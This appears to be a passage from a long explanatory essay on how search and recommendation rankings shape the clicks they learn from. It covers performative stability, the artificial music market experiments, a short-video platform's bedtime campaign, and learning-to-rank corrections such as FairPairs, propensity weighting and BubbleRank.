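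At such an equilibrium, a firm can't gain by switching to the model that looks best on the current data. If the switch would change the data by at most P, on average, then it could raise that model's loss by at most L × P, where L is the largest change in loss per unit of change in the data. The firm's current loss can therefore be at most L × P above the lowest loss on the current data. Since each of n equal firms has at most 1/n of a monopoly's power, this gives:

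loss of each firm's model ≤ lowest loss on the same data + L × P / n

Here P is the power that a monopoly would have. If L is 1 and P is 0.5, the last term is 0.05 for ten firms and 0.005 for a hundred. The term approaches zero as n grows, and according to Corollary 3 in *Performative Power*, if all the firms use the same model, that model approaches a performatively stable one. A monopoly, or a group of firms that colluded, would instead choose a performatively optimal model. Stable and optimal models can be very far apart, so a competitive market can end up with a very different model from a monopoly's.

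The two-result page shows how this can happen. Suppose all firms put A first, and each has a loss of 1 whenever someone in the market doesn't click the result that the firm has put first. If one firm switches to B first, B's click rate rises from 0.30 to 0.60, but only among that firm's share of the users:

| Number of firms | B's click rate across the market | Loss with B first | Loss with A first |
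|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A monopoly would switch to B, the more appealing result. With two or more firms, none would gain by switching alone, so they could all remain with A. Competition preserves the worse order in this example because each firm is too small to change what users click across the market.

The example assumes that each firm's loss depends on the behaviour of the whole population, including people who use its rivals. This fits search engines badly, because a search engine's log and goals mostly depend on the clicks of its own users. If a small engine put B first, B's rate in its own log would rise to the full 0.60, so the firm would have as much reason as a monopoly to keep the change. Corollary 3 fits better where firms try to predict the same data. For example, video creators who post the same videos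 on many sites may not change them to please one small site.

The corollary also doesn't imply that monopolies are good for users, because a monopoly's optimal model is the one that best serves the monopoly's own objective. Suppose a click on A earns the platform two cents and a click on B earns one. Ranking A first then earns 1.3 cents per search, while ranking B first earns 1.1 cents, so the platform's optimal choice is to keep A, the less appealing result, on top.

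## Does a poor ranking survive when the platform keeps learning from its own clicks?

A platform may keep the less appealing result on top because that result earns it more money. It may also do so by mistake, if it can learn only from the clicks its own ranking produced. But platforms usually update their rankings repeatedly by showing a ranking, collecting the clicks and fitting a new ranking to them. Researchers call this cycle retraining.

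Each round replaces the current model θ with the model that has the lowest loss on the data that θ produced:

next model = the φ with the lowest Risk(φ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the clicks recorded under its own ranking leaves it unchanged. Whether a poor ranking survives therefore depends on where repeated retraining leads when it starts from that ranking.

### When retraining settles down

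In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point if three quantities are in the right proportion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the theorem with a short proof. The quantities are:

- Sensitivity, ε. When the model changes by some amount, the data change by at most ε times that amount. The theorem measures the change in the data by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.
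- Strong convexity, γ. Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss forms a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear lowest point.
- Smoothness, s. When a data point changes by some amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most s times that amount.

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ / s. After k rounds:

distance from the stable model ≤ (ε × s / γ)^k × distance at the start

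The proof follows two models that are 1 unit apart through one round of retraining. The data they produce are at most ε apart, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most ε × s at any point. The first loss has zero slope at the model that best fits the first data set, so the second loss has a slope of at most ε × s there. If the second loss has a curvature of γ, that point is within ε × s / γ of its minimum, which is the model that best fits the second data set. The two retrained models are therefore at most ε × s / γ apart. If that fraction is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together. Retraining is then a contraction, and Banach's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves exactly one model unchanged.

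The coin whose chance of heads was 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5) meets the condition. With squared loss, retraining replaces each forecast with the frequency of heads it produced. A forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748. Each round leaves the forecast one fifth as far from the stable value of 0.75 as it was before.

Retraining can still converge to a bad outcome. In Miller and colleagues' example, viewers' interest in a type of video was 0.8 times its promotion, and the best promotion for any fixed level of interest equals that interest. A platform that starts at full promotion, 10, cuts it to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12 as it retrains. Its profit falls from 30 to 19.2, 12.3 and 7.9, and approaches zero, the worst result available. The theorem's condition for convergence holds throughout, with a fraction of 0.8.

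### Why a ranking can get stuck

The theorem does not cover a platform that sorts results by score. Even a tiny change in scores shifts clicks abruptly if it swaps two results, so no finite ε bounds the change in clicks relative to the change in scores. A much larger change in scores has no effect on clicks if the order stays the same.

Without the theorem, retraining may have several resting places or none. On the two-result page, where half of the users look at position 2, a platform that ranks by the latest clicks goes through these steps:

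| Appeal of A and B | Order shown | Clicks on A per search | Clicks on B per search | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | A first | 0.50 | 0.30 | A first |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | A first | 0.20 | 0.30 | B first |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | B first | 0.10 | 0.60 | B first |

Retraining corrects the large error after one round but preserves the small one.

These rates assume a log large enough that chance has no effect. If the platform instead retrained after every 20 searches, using only those searches, B would collect more clicks than A in about 7% of the batches with A first. With B first, A would collect more clicks in fewer than 1% of batches. Over time, the platform would show B first in about nine-tenths of its batches, because chance reverses the worse order more often than the better one. With 1,000 searches in a batch, A would be so far ahead of B that chance would practically never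 reverse them. Collecting more clicks under the same order therefore makes a poor ranking more likely to last.

Some systems never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* repeats an example from Perdomo and colleagues in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The page on which users mistook the top result for an advert behaves the same way.

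### Theorems without the old conditions

Two results from 2026 hold without the restrictions on how people respond, because they let the platform choose among several models at random. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. On the page with the mistaken advert, showing each order half the time is a stable mixture.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* proves that no-regret algorithms, a large class of ordinary learning methods, find such mixtures. Regret is the total loss of the models the platform used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the platform runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it has used, the mixture is stable to within the regret per round.

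The proof needs no assumption about how people react. Low regret means that the models in the mixture can't do much worse on the recorded data than any single alternative. The recorded data differ from what each model would produce on average only by chance, and these differences average zero. The proof also holds when a small change in a score makes two results swap places.

Retraining qualifies if the loss is strongly convex and the platform makes two changes. The platform must fit each new model to its entire history instead of the latest batch, and at the end it must use a mixture of its past models instead of the last one. In the alternating forecasts example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and then uses the average of all past outcomes will next forecast 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, approaching 0.5, which is also the performatively optimal forecast.

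But a poor ranking can pass this test too, so the theorem guarantees that learning settles down but not that it settles on the better ranking. On the two-result page with appeals of 0.5 and 0.6, a platform that always shows A first has no regret, because showing A first looks better than showing B first in every log. The mixture then contains only the worse order.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study how many times a platform must deploy a new model to reach a stable mixture. They note that a large social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the earlier no-regret approach, the number of deployments grows as a power of 1/error, where the error is how far the mixture is from exact stability. Their algorithm needs roughly d × log(1/error)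 deployments, where d is the number of parameters in the model. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/error by 100 but only doubles its logarithm.

With each deployment, the algorithm rules out part of the remaining space of models. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better for the least favourable distribution maps and a small enough error. For a model with thousands of parameters, a guarantee that covers every possible response from users would therefore take more deployments than a platform makes in decades.

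When ε × s / γ is at most 1, the platform can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get one stable model. Above 1, a single stable model may be too hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a family of fixed-point problems that researchers believe have no fast general solution.

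A more optimistic theorem concerns what retraining converges to. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video site, this stable signal could be the quality of a video, and the average watch time would be:

watch time = quality + w × predicted watch time

The number w measures the strength of the feedback that arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 minute and video B a quality of 2, but the platform initially predicts 10 minutes for A and 0 for B. If w is 0.5, three rounds of retraining change the prediction for A to 6, 4 and then 3 minutes, and for B to 2, 3 and then 3.5. B takes the lead in the third round. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 2 minutes for A and 4 for B, in proportion to their quality.

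If w is 1.5, both predictions grow without limit and A stays ahead. Hardt shows that the platform can prevent this by adding a penalty of λ times the squared prediction to the loss, which pulls predictions towards zero. Retraining then converges whenever w is between 0 and 1 + λ. With λ = 1, B overtakes A in the seventh round, and the predictions again settle at 2 and 4. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

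The conclusion that quality wins in the end depends on the formula for watch time. In Hardt's model, an item's advantage shrinks smoothly as its prediction falls. On a ranked page, however, A keeps the full benefit of the top position until B's score passes A's, which may never happen.

The feedback may also be stronger for some items than for others. If w is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, predictions retrained without a penalty settle at 1 / 0.25 = 4 minutes for A and 2 / 0.75 = 2.67 minutes for B, so the worse video permanently ranks first. Here, a penalty of λ = 3 would restore the right order, with predictions of 0.31 minutes for A and 0.53 for B. These predictions are much too low, but that does no harm if the platform uses them only for sorting.

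### A music chart turned upside down

Theory alone can't show how often real audiences correct a bad ranking. In 2008, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts published an experiment that deliberately created one. The 12,207 participants visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site showed how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song and listed the most downloaded songs first.

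After a start-up period, the researchers reversed the chart for some of the participants. The most popular song swapped its position and download count with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. New downloads then added to these false counts.

Salganik and Watts found that for most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, which is partly why the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. The false chart also did lasting damage, because people downloaded fewer songs in total and a song's popularity reflected its appeal less closely.

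Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed these data and gave more weight to the recovery. In all 20 pairs where the inversion favoured the song that people chose less often when they saw no counts, that song's share of new downloads was smaller than its share in the false counts, so its lead was shrinking. Among the second half of participants, the best song got 99 downloads and the worst got 58 in one copy of the market, but in the other they got 75 and 74.

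The two accounts are compatible because a false lead can persist in the running total while it shrinks among new listeners. The experiment ended too early to show which songs would eventually have regained their places.

### Position or popularity?

The inverted chart changed both the position of each song and its visible download count. Search engines don't show click counts next to their results, so only the effect of position carries over directly. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two earlier experiments that help to separate the two effects, with 14,341 participants and the same kind of website.

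In each experiment, the researchers assigned about 1,400 people to a group that saw no download counts, and used that group's choices to measure the quality of each song. They divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where people saw download counts only from their own world. Every count started at zero in all eight worlds, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

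In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in a random order for each participant, so a popular song had no better position than any other. In experiment 2, all participants saw the songs in a single column. The most downloaded song was at the top, except in the comparison group, where the order was random.

Visible counts affected downloads even when position carried no information. In experiment 1, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the same song's success varied more from world to world than chance would explain. Both effects were larger in experiment 2, where position reinforced the counts. In both experiments, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

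The increase from experiment 1 to experiment 2 is probably due in part to sorting, but the layout also changed, from a grid that fitted on one screen to a column that people had to scroll. The participants changed too, from 36% women to 74%, because the researchers recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers. Salganik and colleagues don't believe this affected the findings much. More seriously, neither experiment had a group that saw songs sorted by popularity with the counts hidden, which is how a search engine presents its results.

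Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely each half matched the order of quality. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match. Because each half contains limited data, even people who see no counts would produce a lower figure, which serves as a benchmark. Averaged over the eight worlds, his results are:

| Display | First half | Second half | Benchmark for second half |
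|---|---|---|---|
| Random order with counts | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sorted by downloads with counts | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete by the end of both experiments. That fits the random order well, but the sorted lists were still clearly below their benchmark. In one sorted world the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. In both halves, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere was more popular there than the song that led in all seven other worlds. With the same reservations about layout and participants, these figures suggest that audiences overcome a misleading count sooner than a misleading position.

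### When a false lead shrinks

Van de Rijt argues that a worse option stays ahead permanently, a situation called lock-in, only if its share among new choosers is at least as large as its share among earlier ones. If 90% of earlier people chose it and 65% of new ones do, its overall share falls, the next people see a weaker signal, and its lead shrinks further.

He tested this with 5,068 people recruited online, who chose between two options on seven subjects, including wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. In the first group, which saw no information about other people's choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. A second group saw false counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices, after which real choices updated the counts. The first 100 people in the second group split about evenly. The option the first group preferred eventually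 took the lead in all seven cases and kept it.

This is strong evidence that popularity figures alone rarely keep a worse option ahead, but weaker evidence about rankings, because van de Rijt randomised the two options' positions on the screen and everybody saw both.

He also ran a version in which popularity limited what people saw. Each participant received the options chosen by two randomly selected predecessors. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded that choice automatically, and the participant decided only when the two differed. Let m be the worse option's share of past choices and p the share of people who pick it when offered both. Its share of new choices is then:

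m² + 2 × m × (1 − m) × p

With m = 0.93 and p = 0.4, this comes to about 0.917. The false lead barely changes, although most people who get a choice prefer the other option. If p is above 0.5, the lead grows. That happened in two of the seven cases, where the visible counts led 54% and 55% of people to pick the worse option. With 550 participants, the 54% could be a chance departure from half, so the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how common lock-in is.

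A ranked page lies between these two designs. Users can reach every result, but many never look at the lower ones. Van de Rijt argues that sorted lists usually allow correction, because neighbouring items get nearly equal exposure and a better item can overtake the one above it. This may be true in the middle of a long list, but exposure is far from equal at the top of Google's page, where the first result lost 44% of its clicks when it moved down one place.

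### A recommender that learned from a campaign

None of these experiments involved a platform that was retraining its own model. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a platform that was, a Chinese short-video service with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed. It had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late. For a little over a week, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

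The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, total use was 2.2% higher in the campaign group and late-night use was 14.75% higher, the opposite of what the company had said it wanted. The increases outlasted the campaign, with total use staying almost 1% higher for six weeks and late-night use still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

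Luo and colleagues explain this with what they call an inaction zone, in which the evidence from normal use is too weak to trigger a change in the recommender. Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it received too few responses to correct the error. The campaign showed these people a celebrity video, they responded, and the next updates used their responses. If this account is right, ordinary retraining had left a poor selection in place until an outside disturbance changed it. A platform can also create such disturbances deliberately by varying what it shows.

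The researchers could not observe the updates, but the recommendations changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the campaign group than in the control group, and car videos a 1.8% smaller share. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Use of live streams, which the campaign did not target, stayed the same. This suggests that the reminders had not simply made people like the app more.

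Other details fit the explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, much less than games. The researchers expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates point that way, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance. The result also implies that late-night use rose by about 93% among people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign, a remarkable effect for one short video. The reminders may instead have kept some people up for a different reason, and the recommender then learned from what they watched at night. In either case, it would have learned from behaviour that the campaign had caused.

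More viewing is also a poor measure of quality here, because the company's stated aim was to help people sleep and the recommender may have become better at keeping them awake.

### When position wins and when quality does

Van de Rijt's condition applies to the two-result page. With appeals of 0.5 and 0.6 and A first, A gets 0.50 of every 0.80 new clicks, or 62.5%. Suppose the platform ranks by total clicks so far, and A starts with 93% of them. A's share of the total will fall, as the false leads did in the experiments, but it will level off at 62.5% and A will stay on top. A ranking corrects itself only if the worse result gets less than half of new clicks while it is still first, so a shrinking lead alone is not enough to show correction.

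With appeals of 0.2 and 0.6, the poor ranking eventually corrects itself, because A gets only 40% of new clicks while it is on top. This can take a long time if the platform counts every past click. If A starts with 930 clicks and B with 70, B closes the gap by an average of 0.1 clicks per search and needs about 8,600 searches to catch up. A platform that used only recent clicks would correct the order much sooner.

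If the position-based model holds, the browser experiment's figures for Google imply that a result in second place must be about 1.8 times as appealing as the first to overtake it, and a result in third place about 1.5 times as appealing as the second. A clearly irrelevant page at the top should therefore not last long, but a page that is only somewhat worse than its rival could stay above it indefinitely, especially at the top, where most of the clicks are.

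In the two-result example, half of users look at position 2. If more than five in six did, B would overtake A despite its lower position. Rankings should therefore correct themselves more easily when people compare several results than when they take the first acceptable one.

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a similar balance in a market of 1,000 items. In each step, a simulated user chose an item either by quality or by popularity rank. They varied how often users did each and how steeply attention fell with rank. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the chosen items was 0.67 when everyone chose by quality and 0.5, no better than picking at random, when everyone followed popularity.

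Between these extremes, a little imitation sometimes helped. When attention was inversely proportional to rank, so that the second item got half as much as the first and the third got a third, average quality was highest when about 30% of choices followed popularity. When attention fell much more steeply, the simulated market settled on early favourites before the good items could be identified. When it fell much more gently, following popularity only added noise.

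Google's first result kept about 56% of its clicks when moved to second place and 37% when moved to third, which is close to the favourable case of one half and one third. The match is only suggestive, because the simulated users who follow popularity ignore quality completely, while Google's users still respond to what they see.

In the simulation, users who choose by quality can see it directly. On a real results page, clicks reflect how appealing a result looks, so even a ranking that corrects itself perfectly can move a page with a misleading title to the top and keep it there.

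## How can a platform judge an ordering from clicks that the ordering shaped?

A platform can judge an ordering by varying it at random and comparing the clicks, or by keeping it and adjusting the recorded clicks for position. Either method can reveal that B is more appealing than A on the two-result page, even though the platform has been showing A first, but neither can detect a misleading title.

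### Swapping neighbours at random

Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, proposed a method called FairPairs that never moves a result by more than one place. For each search, the platform does the following:

1. It divides the list into neighbouring pairs, choosing at random whether to start with results 1 and 2 or with results 2 and 3.
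2. It reverses each pair with a probability of 50%.
3. It shows the page and records the clicks.
4. It counts every click on the lower result of a pair as a vote for that result over the one above.

On the two-result page, B's click rate is 0.30 when it is below A, and A's is 0.25 when it is below B. If the platform shows each order in 500 searches, B will get about 150 clicks in second place and A about 125. The position effect cancels out because both counts come from the same position. B's lead of 25 clicks could still be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error is about 28, so the platform would need more searches to be confident in it.

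An older method, which needs no swaps, treats a click on a lower result as evidence that the user preferred it to the higher results she skipped. These preferences always favor a lower result over a higher one, so a program that learned only from them would reverse the list. Random swaps avoid this because each result in a pair is equally likely to be the lower one.

Radlinski and Joachims prove that the more relevant result gets more votes on average under two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are and not on which pages they are. This assumption fails if users skip pages they already know. The second is that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. Users' trust in high positions doesn't bias the comparison, because both results benefit from it equally often.

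They tested the method for about three months on a search engine for arXiv, an archive of research papers, and recorded 44,399 queries. Since nobody had rated the results, they also moved the 50th result into one of the top eight places, assuming it was usually less relevant. The votes favoured the original result over the 50th, and the difference was statistically significant for each of the top five pairs. People were also slightly less likely to click a result just below the 50th one, perhaps because a bad result made them give up. A result's own relevance had a much larger effect, as the second assumption requires.

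But the 50th result is an easy case. For the original top results, the difference was significant only when the researchers combined pairs 1–2 and 2–3.

### Dividing clicks by the chance of being looked at

The other method leaves the order alone. In the position-based model, an item's click rate is e × r, the chance that a user looks at it times its appeal, so dividing the click rate by e gives the appeal:

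| Result, with A first | Recorded click rate | Chance of being looked at | Estimated appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 / 1 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.60 |

Each click on B counts as two, because half the users never looked at it. Researchers call this inverse propensity scoring. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version for training a ranking program. With the right weights, the program's average loss on the log equals the loss it would have if users looked at everything. This holds only if every result has some chance of being looked at and nothing outside the data influences both whether users look and what they find relevant.

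The verdict depends on the platform's estimate of e, the share of users who look at second place. If the platform believes that e is 0.7, it will put B's appeal at 0.30 / 0.7 = 0.43 and wrongly keep A on top. Any estimate above 0.6 leads to the same error. If the estimate is too low, the platform can promote the wrong result. For example, if A had an appeal of 0.6 and B of 0.5, their click rates with A first would be 0.60 and 0.25. A platform that believed e was 0.4 would put B's appeal at 0.625 and move it up.

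Gong and colleagues point out that clicks alone generally don't reveal such errors. In one of their tests, their own method's estimates of the chance that a user looks at a result were off by 0.237 on average, and an established method's estimates were off by 0.248. On the two-result page, overestimating e by a little more than 0.1 is enough to put the results in the wrong order.

Weighting also magnifies chance variation at the bottom of the page. If only 1 in 50 users looks at a position, each click there counts as 50. A result with an appeal of 0.6 would get about 12 clicks in 1,000 searches, and the 95% margin of error on its estimated appeal would be about 0.34. If the same result were in second place, the margin would be about 0.06. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this variation, but a cap makes results in rarely seen positions look less appealing than they are.

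Trust causes a different problem, because it affects people who have already looked. Suppose everybody looks at both results, but trust adds 0.15 to the click rate of whichever is first. With A first, the platform records 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B. Dividing each rate by the share of people who looked, which is 1, changes nothing, so A stays on top. To correct this, the platform would have to subtract the extra 0.15 before dividing, which means estimating two numbers for each position instead of one. Random swaps would still correctly favor B, because in second place B gets 0.60 and A gets 0.50.

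Results can also affect one another's clicks. Suppose A has an appeal (the chance that a user who looks at it clicks) of 0.2 and B has an appeal of 0.15, and users follow the cascade model, reading from the top and stopping at their first click. With A first, 80% of users reach B, so its click rate is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. If the platform assumes from other queries that only half of users look at second place, it will estimate B's appeal at 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 and wrongly promote it. Randomly swapping the two would favour A, because its click rate in second place is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, compared with 0.12 for B.

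### Estimating the chance from past changes of ranking

A platform may not need new swaps to estimate e, because its rankings change anyway. Suppose B's click rate was 0.30 in second place last month and is 0.60 in first place this month. If B's appeal has stayed the same, users look at second place 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 times as often as first. The platform can then use this ratio to correct the clicks on results that have never moved.

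*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of this technique, known as intervention harvesting. The first compares neighbouring positions, the second compares every position with a fixed one, and the third uses all pairs of positions. In the first version, the platform multiplies the ratios between neighbours. If second place gets half as much attention as first, and third gets half as much as second, then third gets a quarter as much as first.

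Comparing a page's clicks before and after it moves can mislead a platform if the page moved because its appeal changed. A page about an election may rise from second place to first because the election is near and more people want to read it. If second place gets half the attention of first and the page's appeal rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the platform would record click rates of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 in second place and 0.60 in first. It would conclude that second place gets only a third of the attention, and would count every click there as three instead of two.

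Random assignment removes this problem. Companies often test a new ranking by showing it to randomly chosen users. If the old and new rankings put the same page in different places, chance alone determines which users see it in which place. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes earlier work that combined several such tests to estimate the effect of position, and cites an experiment in which Bing randomised the positions of its top adverts.

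Athey and colleagues argue that many systems already produce small, unplanned experiments because their algorithms contain some randomness. To use these experiments, a platform would have to record at least one item that it could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was to be shown compared with the one it showed. Their method measures the effects of content, such as a smile in a profile picture, rather than the effects of position. Similar records would help with position too if the platform also stored the places where each item could have appeared. Many companies don't store such probabilities, partly because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation.

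### When position and appeal cannot be told apart

Past clicks are least informative when the old ranking was consistent and good. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) reports simulated click rates of 0.423 for first place and 0.158 for second, and describes its rates as very close to those in real logs from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. If users look at both places equally often, the first result is on average 2.7 times as appealing as the second. But if they look at second place only 37% as often as first, the two results are equally appealing on average, and the ranking has not put more appealing results first. The click rates are consistent with either explanation or any mix of the two.

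Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the right kind would determine its value. More searches with the same fixed order would not help. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Identifiability Matters* that a program sometimes can't recover relevance by fitting a model to clicks. Their condition can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots if the same page has appeared in both positions for the same query. The platform can compare all positions only if the lines connect every dot to the rest, directly or through other dots. If pages have moved only between positions 1 and 2 and between positions 3 and 4, no line connects the top two positions to the bottom two.

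A platform can sometimes estimate the effect of position by comparing clicks on similar pages, rather than on the same page, in different positions. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies two-tower models, in which one neural network scores a page's content and another scores its position. The platform trains both networks together to predict clicks, then ranks pages with the content network alone. If two nearly identical bicycle shops appear in different positions for similar queries, the difference in their clicks is evidence of position's effect. This works less well as the platform describes pages in more detail, because fewer pages then count as nearly identical.

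Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also explain why earlier studies found that two-tower models ranked worse when they learned from clicks on a better ranking. Zhang and Bendersky, among others, had looked for the cause in the link between position and relevance that a good ranking creates (*Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank*, 2023). Hager and colleagues prove that this link does no harm if the model describes users correctly and the data identify its parameters. If the model is wrong, its errors can correlate with the old ranking, and that ranking then makes the bias worse.

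They demonstrated this with a million simulated searches based on data from Bing. In one test, the old ranking used 136 facts about each page, but the new model used only 100 of them. The model then attributed some of the effect of the missing facts to position, and its error grew as the old ranking became less random. Giving more weight to pages in positions where they rarely appeared removed most of this extra error. It did not help when the old ranking never varied, because there were no clicks to reweight for pages in positions where they had never appeared.

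A platform could at least find out how uncertain its estimates are. If e for second place could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, B's appeal could be anywhere from 0.75 down to 0.43, and the platform can't tell from the log whether B is better than A. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that the leading methods produce a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. Their model gives a range of plausible values for each position and result. They warn that training could in theory shrink every range to a single point, so the ranges are a rough guide and not exact confidence intervals.

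### What happened on Baidu's logs

Most tests of these corrections use simulated clicks, so the researchers already know the right answer. Baidu allowed a harder test by releasing more than 1.2 billion search sessions from 2022, along with experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. The team that published the data found that none of four standard corrections did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks. But the team took its figures for the position effect from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. A random order also scored higher than any of the team's models.

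In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager and colleagues repeated the test more carefully on a sample of about 1.8 million sessions. Four ways of estimating the position effect gave similar results, all showing attention falling steeply from the top. The corrections consistently improved click predictions but made little or no difference to how well the rankings matched the experts' ratings. The training method and the information used about each page mattered far more.

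The researchers also trained six language models from scratch, one for each method. They scored each ranking by adding up the experts' ratings of its top ten results, giving lower places less weight. A random order scored about 6.7. When the model learned from each result separately, training on raw clicks scored 7.25, a two-tower model 7.46 and inverse weighting 6.30. When it learned from whole lists, raw clicks scored 8.48 and inverse weighting 7.45. With only one model per method, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a simple word-matching formula that used no clicks scored higher than every model trained on them.

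These results don't show that the arithmetic of weighting is wrong. The experts may have disagreed with users about what was relevant, in which case even a perfect estimate of appeal to users would score badly. The models also learned from the ten results that users saw, while the experts rated documents from the top thousand, including many that Baidu would never have shown. Hager and colleagues think it unlikely that the position effect was unidentifiable, because their four estimates agreed. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but three of the four estimates relied on the same past changes in ranking, which Baidu's algorithm probably didn't make at random.

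A newer analysis of the same logs had more success. Ma trained a ranking program on how far down the page users looked instead of on what they clicked. A user who looks at the fourth result was not satisfied by the first three, so where she stops is evidence about every result above that point. The rankings matched the experts' ratings better than comparable ones trained on clicks. But Ma notes that depth alone can't distinguish a satisfied user from one who gave up. A later event such as a purchase would help.

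### Exploring without spoiling the page

If the platform can't tell from old logs which order is best, it has to try other orders, which researchers call exploration. Some users will then see worse pages. On the two-result page, showing each order half the time gives an average of 0.825 clicks per search. That is 0.025 less than always showing B first, but 0.025 more than always showing A first.

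In *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, Ganguly (2026) calculates how the risk depends on where the relevant results stand and how far they may move. For example, a list of 100 results with one relevant result might score 1 if that result is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on. Moving the relevant result to a random place changes the score by an average of 0.95 if it started first, but by only 0.09 if it started tenth. FairPairs moves the first result down one place in a quarter of searches, so the average loss is only 0.125 when the relevant result starts first. Ganguly compared a version of the theory with three real ranking systems and found that it described most small changes well but often underestimated the largest ones.

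Li, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *BubbleRank*, combine gentle swaps with continuous learning. Their algorithm starts with the platform's existing list and randomly swaps neighbours, as FairPairs does. It counts only searches in which the user clicked exactly one of the two. Let s be the number of these clicks on B minus the number on A, and m their total. The algorithm settles on B above A once:

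s > 2 × √(m × ln(1/δ))

The number δ controls how cautious the algorithm is. Once the order of a pair of results is settled, the algorithm stops swapping them at random. A good result low on the list can therefore rise one place at a time.

The safety guarantee limits the number of wrongly ordered pairs, in which the less appealing result is higher. For a list of K results and n searches, with δ set to 1/n⁴, there is a probability of at least 1 − K²/n that the algorithm never shows a page with more than K/2 wrongly ordered pairs beyond those in the starting list. With ten results and 5 million searches, that means at most five extra wrong pairs out of 45, with a probability of at least 99.998%. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that users look at higher positions at least as often as lower ones.

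Being this cautious takes many searches. On the two-result page, exactly one result gets a click in 52.5% of randomised searches, and B gains 0.075 votes on A per search on average. With δ set for 5 million searches, B needs about 23,000 randomised searches to win. An ordinary 95% test would typically favour B after a few hundred, but a platform that kept repeating it would eventually make mistakes.

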